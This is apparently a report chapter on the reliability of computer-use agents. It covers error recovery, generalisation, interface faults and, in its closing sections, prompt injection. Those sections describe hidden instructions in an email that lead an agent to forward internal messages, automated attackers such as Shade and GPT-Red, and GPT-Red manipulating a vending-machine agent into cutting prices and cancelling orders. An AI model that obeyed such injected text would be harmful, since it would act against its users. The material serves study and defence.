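Even with clear instructions, an agent can choose among several methods, some less reliable than others. On the clarified tasks, a language model compared successful and failed attempts, then wrote advice and a plan for the next ones. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 0.576 to 0.651 and Kimi's from 0.382 to 0.424. Claude's fell from 0.673 to 0.632 after the first round, then rose to 0.662 after the second.

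The researchers suspect that the advice was incomplete for Claude because Claude often works through code. The model that wrote the advice relied on visible changes between screenshots, and code can change a file without changing the screen. The method also requires information about which earlier attempts succeeded, which the checking scripts supplied in this experiment.

### Recovering from mistakes

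An agent can make the same mistake in two attempts and fail only one of them, because it corrects the mistake in the other. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) mapped the screens of ten phone apps and traced 3,718 attempts by 11 models across those screens. In 51% of the successful attempts, the agent left every valid route or went in a loop before finishing. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but the lowest recovery score. That score covers only the times a model strayed, so for a model that seldom strays it may be based on a few hard cases.

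In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can put a computer back as it was before a mistake. They began with successful attempts, replayed the recorded actions of each one three times, and kept only the attempts that succeeded every time. This made it more likely that later failures came from the agent and not from unpredictable software. They then replayed each attempt up to a chosen step and had a copy of the agent deliberately make a mistake, usually a single wrong action.

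The agent under test took over from there, with a limited number of steps. The researchers then replayed the remaining actions of the original attempt. They counted a recovery only if the replay completed the task and the restored screen closely matched the earlier one. A matching screenshot alone would not be enough, because a settings file could have changed without the change showing on screen.

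When the agents had only their original instructions, they rarely restored the earlier state. The table shows the results on OSWorld.

| Model | Up to 2 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Bang and colleagues conclude that extra steps don't solve the problem, but the decline may partly reflect how the test works. An agent that undoes its mistake in one step and then carries on with the task will have moved past the target state by step ten, and the test counts that as a failure. The figures show how often agents go back, which is less often than they get a task back on track.

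When the researchers showed the agents the earlier screen and told them to return to it, the recovery rate rose by an average of 17.9 percentage points. The agents had some ability to undo mistakes but little tendency to use it. EvoCUA remained very poor at this even with instructions, which leads Bang and colleagues to suspect that training on demonstrations that only move forward weakens recovery. But UI-TARS-1.5, which also had specialised training, restored the earlier state in 27% to 32% of the short tests, compared with at most 4% for EvoCUA, so something more specific than specialised training must explain the difference.

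Adding a recovery stage made little difference on full OSWorld tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 70.3% to 71.8% and Qwen3.5-9B from 38.8% to 41.6%, while EvoCUA and UI-TARS-1.5 got slightly worse. With two runs per setting, these changes are close to normal variation. A botched recovery can also cause new errors. One agent scrolled to find Times New Roman as if it had returned to an open font list, but a terminal window was covering the screen.

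In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured whether an agent can still finish a task after a mistake, by any route. They recreated real errors from failed attempts and let another agent take over. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of the tasks when it took over one step after the error, but 33.5% when it took over five steps after, probably because the computer's state was further from the goal and the history contained more misleading actions. Mistakes in planning or in judging progress were harder to repair than misplaced clicks.

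Recognising an error was not enough to fix it. GPT-5.1 recognised about 34% of the errors both alone and with a separate model that located things on the screen. Five steps after the error, it completed 11.2% of tasks alone and 29.1% with the second model.

Training can help an agent recover from errors if the examples contain the kinds of mistakes agents make. Bu and colleagues trained models on 100,000 steps, 10,000 of which showed errors being corrected. Pass^4 on OSWorld was 8.4% when people had made those errors and 11.6% when agents had made them, with the other 90,000 steps unchanged. This supports the earlier argument that an agent needs practice on the screens its own errors lead to. In a related experiment, however, raising the share of corrections from 10% to 30% of the data lowered success on single attempts from 21.4% to 14.8%, apparently because the agent spent too much effort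 reconsidering.

### What repeated runs predict

Running an agent repeatedly on a task gives an estimate of its chance of completing that task. The estimate is rough unless there are many runs. If an agent succeeds in 20 out of 20 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The estimate also applies only to the conditions of the test, which for Claude Sonnet 4.6 included the appearance of the desktop.

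*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so a high score does not mean that the agent performs well. At p = 0.9 the score is 0.64, and at p = 0.5 it is 0. GPT-5 in Agent S3 completed 36% of its tasks on every attempt and failed 22% on every attempt, so it was fully consistent on about 58%.

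An agent's actions are harder to predict than the outcome. Suppose a policy gives its most likely action a probability of 0.95 at each of 20 steps. The chance that it takes the most likely action every time is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so most attempts include at least one less likely action. Many of these are harmless, since a different click can open the same menu, but others have effects that a test of the final result may miss. For example, the agent could submit the expense claim correctly in nearly all of ten test runs without searching the employee's email, then search it for a missing receipt on the eleventh.

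## Can agents handle software and actions missing from their training?

A success rate from repeated runs applies to the software tested, but the software an agent uses can change. Suppose an agent has practised claiming train fares on one company's claims site. It may then have to claim for a hotel on the same site, a new task in familiar software. The company may also switch to a different claims site, or move its staff from Linux to Windows. On the new site, users may have to draw a signature with the mouse, when the agent has only practised clicking and typing.

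Researchers test unfamiliar software and unfamiliar actions separately because an agent can handle one and fail at the other. They usually call something "unseen" if it is missing from the data they trained the agent on, but the general model they started from may already have been trained on it.

### New tasks and new apps

AndroidWorld-Generalization, a 2026 test that uses phone apps, can test agents at three degrees of novelty, with unseen instances, unseen task templates or unseen apps. A template is a reusable type of task, such as adding a contact, and an instance fills in the details, such as the contact's name and number. *CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning in 12 apps raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate by 26.1 percentage points on unseen instances but by only 8.3 points on unseen apps. If the 8.3-point figure comes from the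 48-task version of the test that the paper uses, it represents a gain of only four tasks and is therefore imprecise.

An unseen instance of a task is only mildly new, since the same steps work with different details. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) tests larger changes. It gave 13 phone agents the same tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark's apps and in other apps of the same category. Some tasks came from AndroidWorld and others were new. The table gives average success rates.

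| | AndroidWorld's apps | New apps |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's tasks | 46.0% | 32.7% |
| New tasks | 45.2% | 31.4% |

Changing the tasks made almost no difference to the agents' scores, even though developers had tuned several of the agents on AndroidWorld's own tasks. Scores fell by more than 13 points when the app changed. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop, because the new apps may be harder to use for people as well as agents.

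The average is also a poor predictor of how an agent will do in any single app. On AndroidWorld's tasks, the agent Mobile-Agent-v3 averaged 34.5% in the new apps, but the standard deviation across those apps was 30.1 points. It must have done well in some and failed at nearly everything in others.

In *AppBuddy* (2021), an agent learned to set an alarm in one clock app but failed to set one in another. The researchers concluded that it had probably memorised the ID of the element to choose at each step instead of learning what the element's label meant. They then shuffled the screen description during training so that memorised IDs no longer worked. This forced the agent to rely on the elements' features, and it could then set an alarm in the second app. Agents that work from screenshots don't see these IDs, but they could make a similar mistake, such as learning that "Submit" is always at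 the bottom right.

Finding a button can require knowledge of a particular program. Zhang and colleagues, who built the CUActSpot grounding test, give the example of Photoshop's dodge tool, which is hard to click without knowing what its icon looks like. They compared scores on ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-Vision, a less prominent grounding test that covers different software. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B scored 71.1% on the first and 37.4% on the second, while GPT-5.4 scored 44.5% and 37.9%. A gap like GUI-Owl's could arise if developers collected training data for the software in the better-known test, but Zhang and colleagues caution that it isn't direct evidence of overfitting, because the tests also differ in design.

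### Training on invented software

If agents learn the conventions of particular programs, training on a wide variety of programs should help. For *SoftwareGym*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 design and code 182 desktop applications for this purpose, in twelve categories that include mail, spreadsheets and video players. To keep the applications in a category from looking alike, they required any two to differ in at least two of four respects: navigation, screen layout, how users browse items, and where actions are placed. Another model tested each application with a mouse and keyboard and reported what didn't work. The share of tests that passed rose from 54.9% for the first versions to 91.5% for the third. Each application cost about $71 on average.

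Jin and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate recorded work in these applications and tested it on 244 OSWorld tasks in eight real applications. Its pass@3 rose from 41.39% (101 tasks) to 56.97% (139 tasks) without any training on OSWorld's applications. A second copy, trained on a matched amount of work in OSWorld's own applications, reached 61.48%. The table gives pass@3 for some of the applications.

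| Application | Before training | Trained on invented software | Trained on OSWorld's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 28.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% |
| VS Code (programming) | 30.4% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 48.9% | 53.2% | 68.1% |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 27.7% | 31.9% | 44.7% |
| All eight | 41.4% | 57.0% | 61.5% |

Training on invented software worked at least as well as training on the real programs for Chrome and VS Code. In Calc, it helped the agent complete only two more tasks out of 47, while training on Calc itself added eight, even though the invented software included spreadsheet programs. One possible reason is that spreadsheet tasks depend more on where a particular program keeps its functions.

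Jin and colleagues call OSWorld "strictly out-of-domain" for this model. The individual programs were new to it, but the label overstates how unfamiliar the test was. Of the 182 applications, 121 belong to categories that OSWorld also covers, so the model mostly met new programs of a familiar kind. The model also scored low before training, averaging 28.4% on a single attempt, whereas Chen and colleagues measured the same base model at 38.8% on the full OSWorld set, which includes tasks that span several applications. Part of the rise to 46.8% may therefore come from learning to work in this particular harness.

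The invented applications can also test other agents, which can't have practised on software that didn't exist when they were trained. Jin and colleagues wrote ten tasks for one application in each category, 120 in total. The table compares pass@3 on these tasks and on OSWorld.

| Model | OSWorld | Invented applications |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.8% | 74.2% |
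| EvoCUA-32B | 67.6% | 35.0% |
| DART-GUI-7B | 50.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 41.4% | 25.8% |

EvoCUA-32B trails GPT-5.4 by six points on OSWorld and by 39 on the invented applications. DART-GUI-7B, which Yoon and colleagues say was trained on tasks derived from a benchmark, beats the untrained Qwen model on OSWorld but does only half as well as that model on the invented applications. OpenAI's models may have an advantage on these applications because GPT-5.5 wrote them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also did well. A good OSWorld score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can use an unfamiliar program, especially if the agent specialised in OSWorld's kind of task. These tests measure only competence, not whether an agent on the new claims site would still ask before submitting the claim.

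### From Linux to Windows

Chen and colleagues trained HybridCUA, which can use both the screen and a shell, only on Linux. Windows shells use different commands. For example, the command to copy a file is cp on Linux, while the full command in PowerShell, a Windows shell, is Copy-Item. On Windows Agent Arena, the agent issued PowerShell commands even though its training demonstrations contained none. It scored 36.0%, compared with 32.0% for the base model using the screen alone.

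Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned when to use the shell for a task, and that this knowledge carried over to Windows. But the agent also had to know PowerShell commands. It most likely learned these in general pretraining, since the web has many PowerShell examples. The instructions may also have helped, because Chen and colleagues note that a test on another operating system requires an explicit description of its command interface, which could name PowerShell.

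The commands themselves are more informative than the improvement in the score. Four points on 154 tasks is about six tasks, from a single run of each model. HybridCUA also had both a shell and extra training, and either could have contributed to the gain. On OSWorld, the version trained with the screen alone achieved most of the full agent's gain. Without a similar version on Windows, nobody can tell how much of the gain there came from using the shell.

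Pretraining also complicates the other tests. A model that has never practised in LibreOffice may have read its manual and thousands of questions from its users. Yoon and colleagues warn that agents' training data may even include OSWorld's tasks. Testing agents on an invented spreadsheet program only partly avoids this problem, because every large model has read about spreadsheets, though none has read about that particular program.

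### Dragging, drawing and selecting text

An agent may also lack practice with a type of action. Zhang and colleagues designed CUActSpot, published in May 2026, to test the drags, drawings and text selections that older data mostly left out. Its 206 handmade samples cover all five kinds of target, from standard controls to natural images. In one sample, the agent must drag from the corner of a spreadsheet cell to copy its formula into the six cells below. In another, it must outline a tree's reflection in water. Three people who had not written the samples tried them, and the designers removed any that people couldn't complete.

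The model sees a screenshot and an instruction and returns the points where it would act. The designers marked correct regions on each screenshot and, for some samples, banned regions. Scoring follows three rules:

- Any point in a banned region makes the answer wrong. Otherwise a model could score by scattering points all over the screen.
- If order matters, as in a drag along an arrow, the points must reach the correct regions in the right order.
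- If order doesn't matter, as in selecting a sentence, every correct region needs at least one point.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model for these actions, the 4-billion-parameter Phi-Ground-Any. They started from Phi-3.5-VL because they wanted a base model with no pretraining on screens. They produced about 50 million examples using programs that drew each screen and so had the position of everything on it. One program scattered 15 kinds of shape over a blank canvas, for example, and another rendered text in 2,500 fonts. They gave the positions to OpenAI's o3 model, which wrote tasks to match. Some tasks required a little geometry, such as working out where to drag an arrow so that its tip touches the top of an ellipse.

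The table shows CUActSpot scores next to scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests only clicks. The overall score is the average of the scores for the five kinds of target.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | Controls | Text | Tables | Canvas | Images | CUActSpot overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5 | 73.7 | 43.8 | 87.5 | 65.6 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.9 | 68.8 | 39.1 | 52.4 | 52.5 |
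| Phi-Ground-Any | 26.3 | 44.7 | 34.4 | 68.8 | 40.6 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| Phi-Ground-Any, after more click training | 41.5 | 52.6 | 18.8 | 59.4 | 32.8 | 19.0 | 36.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 42.6 | 42.1 | 28.1 | 34.4 | 14.1 | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 71.1 | 23.7 | 15.6 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 15.4 |

GPT-5.4 scored highest overall but failed most of the text samples, which involve tasks such as placing the cursor between two words. GUI-Owl had by far the best ScreenSpot-Pro score in the table but the worst CUActSpot score.

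To see which kind of skill matters for whole tasks, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 plan every step on OSWorld while different models chose where on the screen to act. GPT-5.4 completed 37.7% of tasks when paired with GUI-Owl and 42.4% with Phi-Ground-Any, which scores 45 points lower on the ScreenSpot-Pro click test. That test therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order for OSWorld, but the experiment compares too few models to show that CUActSpot is a good predictor in general.

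### Actions the data left out

Zhang and colleagues divide CUActSpot into 33 detailed types of task. Their synthetic data covered 20 of these, but the trained model solved at least one sample from 27 types. They describe this as limited "compositional generalization", meaning that the model combined skills it had learned separately. For example, a model that has practised selecting text and acting on regions of a picture might be able to select text inside a picture.

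One success is a low bar. With 206 samples and 33 types, there are about six samples per type. If a model has a 10% chance on each of six samples, the chance that it solves at least one is

1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47

If the chance on each sample is 20%, the probability is 0.74, so the count of 27 may include several types that the model usually gets wrong.

The model also trained on recordings of human work from OpenCUA, which made up 6% of the training mix and which it went through about three and a half times. People at work drag files, resize columns and select text, so the recordings may have included some of the 13 types missing from the synthetic data. OpenCUA's 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8 on CUActSpot without any of the synthetic data, which suggests that the recordings contain a lot of relevant practice.

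A smaller experiment from the same study is better evidence because the researchers added one kind of data at a time, ending with the recordings.

| Training data so far | Controls | Text | Tables | Canvas | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 31.6 | 6.3 | 21.9 | 9.4 | 4.8 |
| + text | 34.2 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 9.4 | 4.8 |
| + tables | 23.7 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| + canvas | 28.9 | 25.0 | 46.9 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
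| + images | 26.3 | 28.1 | 50.0 | 29.7 | 23.8 |
| + OpenCUA recordings | 34.2 | 31.3 | 56.3 | 37.5 | 26.2 |

The model's score on natural images rose from 4.8 to 16.7 before it had trained on any image tasks of this kind. Practice drawing on a canvas probably helped it outline things in photographs. Its performance on tables also improved when the researchers added text to the training data, and again when they added canvases. More training on only one kind of data didn't produce lasting gains, so variety itself seems to matter.

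The effect is real but modest. Judging by the percentages, there were about 42 image samples, so the rise amounts to five more correct answers. Scores moved by about three points between neighbouring checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and the researchers reported the best checkpoint each time, which tends to inflate the results. For most kinds of target, scores rose most when the model trained on that kind directly. The appendix states that clicking a filled cell and clicking an empty one are "entirely different tasks" and that training on one doesn't carry over to the other. This is hard to reconcile with the claim of generalisation, unless training transfers between some pairs of tasks and not others.

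### Better at clicking, worse at everything else

Zhang and colleagues then gave the finished model more training on clicks alone, using screens from common software. Its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 26.3 to 41.5, and its score on standard controls in CUActSpot also rose. But its overall CUActSpot score fell from 44.4 to 36.5, well beyond the usual variation, and its scores for text and for natural images fell by more than 40%.

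The model had earlier trained on millions of examples involving text and images, but later training evidently weakened what it had learned from them. A neural network uses the same parameters for many skills, so an update that makes it better at clicking can also change how it drags.

An agent can therefore succeed at actions missing from its training data and fail at actions included in it. HybridCUA used PowerShell even though its demonstrations contained none. Phi-Ground-Any trained on millions of examples of selecting text, but after one more round of training on clicks, it failed four out of five text samples. Competence also depends on the order and proportions of the training data, and on pretraining, which outsiders can't inspect for most commercial models. Testing an agent on an action is therefore a more reliable way to find out whether it can perform it than checking whether the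 action was in its training data.

### Manuals and tutorials

Sometimes an agent's training hasn't taught it which menu contains a function. Yoon and colleagues built a system called MAGE that looks this up in the program's manual. It finds sections related to the instruction and gives them, with the first screenshot, to a language model, which writes a plan naming the menus and buttons to use. The agent then chooses its actions with the plan in its history, which can make it more likely to open the right menu.

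Manuals are limited as a guide because they may describe an older version of the software or a button that the user's employer has disabled. MAGE's plan also stays fixed for the whole attempt, so it carries the same risk as the fixed plans in the reliability experiments.

Yoon and colleagues therefore use the manual for training as well. A language model reads each section and writes tasks that need the function it describes, each with a plan. It adds a preparatory task where necessary, since an agent can't practise renaming a channel in Slack, the workplace chat program, until a channel exists. The agent attempts the tasks several times, and a vision-language model judges success from the last five screenshots. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent on those judgments, so no person has to demonstrate the tasks. Because the judge sees only those screenshots, it could pass an attempt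 that damaged something off screen.

They tested the method with UI-TARS-1.5 and EvoCUA in five OSWorld applications and report higher success rates than the baselines. They also wrote 30 new tasks for Slack, in case the agents had already been trained on OSWorld's tasks. Web tutorials can serve the same purpose as manuals. Yoon and colleagues describe an earlier system, RAG-GUI, that turns tutorials into guidelines for an agent without changing its parameters.

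### Practice in the new app

Guo and colleagues let an agent practise in the unfamiliar app instead. A separate model compares the agent's successful and failed attempts and writes notes for it on when a procedure applies, what its steps are, what can go wrong and how to check the result. The agent also learns through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a small set of extra parameters. It can bring notes from apps it already knows, but only if they contain no app names, button labels or coordinates, which could mislead it in the new app.

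They tested the method in two ways, with a different model for each. The first test used new instances of task templates the agent had practised, and the second used new templates in the same apps. The last two columns split the results of the second test by whether the agent's earlier training had included an app of the same category.

| What the agent used | Practised templates | New templates | New templates, known category | New templates, new category |
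|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier training only | 27.1% | 38.6% | 47.2% | 29.4% |
| Notes from other apps | 28.8% | 43.3% | 56.5% | 29.4% |
| Practice, adjusting parameters | 37.5% | 40.0% | 53.7% | 25.5% |
| Practice, writing notes | 35.0% | 48.1% | 63.9% | 31.4% |
| Practice, doing both | 45.0% | 52.9% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Adjusting the parameters alone added 10.4 points when the test reused the templates the agent had practised, but only 1.4 when the templates were new. The agent had apparently learned the practised tasks more than the app itself. Notes carried over better to new templates, perhaps because a written procedure is easier to apply to a different task in the same app.

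The notes may also make reinforcement learning more productive. In one practice run in Chrome, every attempt failed for 11 rounds, so the agent could learn nothing from the rewards. In round 12, with revised notes, one attempt in four succeeded, which gave the training a success to reinforce.

Practice helped least in apps from new categories, where the agent needed it most. Doing both raised success there from 29.4% to 34.3%. Judging from the percentages, there were about 51 test attempts, so the gain is two or three successes.

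Practising in a new app also requires conditions that many users don't have. An agent could make up to 160 attempts in each app, and a run took nine or ten hours on a high-end graphics processor. Guo and colleagues used phone emulators that reset after each attempt and a program that checked the result. A company with a new claims site would need a test copy of it, because an agent practising on the live site would fill the finance department's queue with invented claims.

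## How much does the content of a page change what an agent does?

Moving the dock and changing the wallpaper made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less reliable, although neither was relevant to its tasks. The content of a page affects an agent more directly, because the agent is supposed to act on it. If the claims site shows a red message that the day must come before the month, the agent should retype the date. For the same reason, a pop-up, a wrong label or a hidden instruction can also change what the agent does next.

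### One input for instructions and pages

The history h that an agent acts on has two parts. One part, u, is what the user and the developers wrote, and the other, w, is what has come from the screen:

π(a | h) = π(a | u, w)

Whoever writes the page chooses some of w, and so has some control over the probability of every action. The model processes u and w together as one sequence. The harness can add markers to show which part came from the user, but the markers are part of the same sequence, and training determines how much they affect what the model does.

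Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text that a visitor typed into a search box could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Today's language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and other text.

An agent can't solve the problem by refusing every instruction on a page, because legitimate pages also contain many instructions. For example, the agent should follow an instruction on the claims site to attach a receipt before continuing, but ignore a request in the receipt for the employee's bank details. It has to judge who probably wrote each instruction and whether the employee would want the agent to follow it.

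### Pop-ups, lost connections and other ordinary faults

Most disruptions to an agent are not hostile. In the AgentHijack benchmark, Sun and colleagues paired each of OSWorld's 369 tasks with each of nine common faults, making 3,321 tasks. Some faults change what the agent sees, such as a pop-up or a line of subtitles from a video player. Others change the state of the computer while the agent is working, for example by simulating an accidental click or minimising a window. The remaining two are a missing network connection at the start and a login check. The table gives success rates for three of the agents.

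| Fault | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% | 15.5% | 5.2% |
| Changed resolution | 11.7% | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3% | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Subtitles | 22.8% | 19.3% | 6.3% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% | 18.9% | 2.8% |
| Accidental click | 22.5% | 14.4% | 4.6% |
| Minimised window | 20.8% | 15.2% | 2.8% |
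| No network | 22.0% | 19.8% | 7.0% |
| Login check | 10.5% | 9.4% | 7.8% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored highest when there were no faults, but pop-ups cut its successes by more than half, leaving it well behind the larger UI-TARS model. Its score without faults is therefore a poor guide to how it copes with interruptions. The login figures are harder to interpret, because an agent that doesn't know the password can't get past the check. The sensible response is to stop and say so, but the benchmark would still count that as a failure.

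These agents are far weaker than current ones, and they had at most 15 steps, so wasting two on a pop-up could make them fail a task. The sizes of the drops may not apply to newer agents, but the mistakes are more informative. Agents clicked on pop-ups that weren't covering the button they needed. When an accidental click opened a menu, they often assumed they had opened it themselves and started working in it. Without a network connection, they kept trying actions that couldn't succeed.

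A slow page can cause the same confusion about what has happened. If the agent clicks "Submit" and the next screenshot shows an unchanged form, the click may have missed, or the site may still be processing the claim. The agent can't tell which from the screenshot alone, and clicking again may file a duplicate if the first click worked. A careful agent would therefore wait or check the list of submitted claims before trying again.

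Sun and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5 with reinforcement learning in which attempts at the same task ran under different faults. They also added an "onlooker", a second copy of the model that describes each change on the screen and checks for faults before the task starts. Success with pop-ups rose from 10.3% to 21.5%, while success without faults rose only from 24.2% to 27.8%, so the agent had become much less sensitive to pop-ups in particular. With a changed resolution, it improved by less than one point. They drew their 128 training tasks from the benchmark itself, so the results don't show how the agent would handle a kind of fault it had never encountered.

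### Wrong labels and designs that steer people

A mislabelled button can mislead an agent that reads the screen correctly. Suppose a developer reuses an old form and leaves the words "Save draft" on a button that now submits a claim. An agent trying to save a draft clicks that button and files an unfinished claim. The click would pass a grounding test because it landed on the button labelled "Save draft". The agent can discover the problem only afterwards, if the site shows a reference number instead of a saved draft.

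A button's label in the accessibility tree can also differ from its label on the screen. If someone changes the visible text to "Cancel claim" but forgets to update the description for screen readers, the tree may still list the button as "Cancel editing". An agent that sees both labels could notice the conflict, but one that receives only the tree would click the button expecting to leave the form and might withdraw the claim instead.

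Some pages are designed to mislead, even though every label is accurate. A travel site may pre-tick the insurance box, show a countdown beside the fare, or make "Accept all" a bright button and "Reject" a line of grey text. These designs exploit people's haste and inattention. An agent doesn't get impatient, but there are other reasons to expect these designs to influence it.

The agent may have learned to click "Accept all" from the people in its training recordings, and a reward check that tests only for a ticket to Leeds would not penalise unwanted insurance. A box that is already ticked is a harder problem, because it works on any agent that changes only the fields its instruction mentions. How strongly such designs affect a given agent has to be tested, but agents in AgentHijack clicked on pop-ups unnecessarily, which suggests that prominence alone can attract an agent.

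### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in a page, file or message that an agent treats as an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the company's pre-release tests of the model, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward internal messages to an outsider. The user asks the agent only to summarise the inbox, but if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the agent will read it, and doesn't need access to the user's computer.

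Published success rates for prompt injection attacks are hard to compare because they depend on the attacker as well as the model. Developers report the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and the second figure rises with the number of attempts. Safeguards outside the model also affect the rates. For example, Anthropic uses probes that inspect incoming content and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it.

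For screen tasks, the card reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade refines its attacks in response to what the model does, and it made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. All the models in the table used extended reasoning.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
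|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 1.93% | 5 of 14 |

The probes made little difference here. Reasoning mattered more for Opus 5: without it, 3.57% of attacks succeeded. Fable 5.1's rate reflects two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts, too few to show that it is safer than Opus 5. In one of the two, a filter for risky subjects had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as it does for customers.

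A separate browser test used 110 scenarios that the models had never seen in training, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 29 attempts (2.64%), spread across ten scenarios. Older models that took over some requests accounted for 21 of those successes. With the probes and a second filter that blocks dangerous actions, no attack succeeded. That is encouraging, but at 95% confidence it is still consistent with attacks succeeding in up to 2.7% of scenarios. The attacks were also developed against Claude Opus 4.7, not against the combination of model and safeguards.

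Gray Swan also runs a benchmark, created with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, that covers models from several companies. It contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on more than one model. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The Claude models were tested without special protection against injection.

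| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was less resistant in screen tasks than its average suggests. Its rate at 15 attempts was 4.1% in those tasks, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tasks that used only tool calls.

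### How small rates add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try has an independent probability p = 0.01 of success, the chance that an attack works at least once in k = 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The same arithmetic makes long tasks difficult, except that here the attacker needs only one success.

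Real attempts are not independent. At Fable 5's rate of 2.50% per attempt, the formula predicts a success within 200 attempts in 99% of scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only six of 14, or 43%. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern. According to VentureBeat, attacks on it in screen tasks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% rate per attempt would have pushed the chance of a success above 98% within 20 attempts.

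The formula overestimates because attacks always fail in some scenarios and succeed repeatedly in others. This helps the average user less than it seems to, because an attacker can concentrate on the scenarios where attacks work. All five successful attacks on Opus 5 came in one scenario, where the success rate was 2.5%, compared with 0.18% overall.

An attacker can also try many users once instead of one user many times. If 1,000 agents read the same malicious email and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, ten will obey on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. The outcomes may well be closely linked, since many of the agents could be running the same model. Most emails would then work on no agents, and an occasional one would work on many at once.

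For an ordinary user, the risk also depends on how often the agent encounters an attack. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection and 1% of injections worked, an agent would follow one about once every 100,000 pages. Anthropic argues that its automated tests overstate the danger because real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking and could be caught each time they try.

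An experiment by OpenAI weakens the first part of that argument. The company had an automated attacker, GPT-Red, practise on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. However, GPT-Red had a description of the system and could watch the simulated agent's actions, which is more help than most outsiders would get.

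### Training against attacks

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains how the company trained that attacker and then used it to protect other models. In the first stage, OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models together through reinforcement learning. Each practice scenario specified what the attacker controlled, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack worked, and a defender earned one when it resisted the attack and completed the original task. Without the second condition, a defender could earn a perfect score by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

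OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. One type of attack that had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability. Indirect attacks, which arrive through pages, files and tools, are more relevant to computer use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that these succeeded more often than direct ones. The model resisted more than 97% of indirect attacks on several of OpenAI's own tests of browsing and developer tools, so its failure rate on those tests could have been nearly 3%, far above the 0.05% for direct injections.

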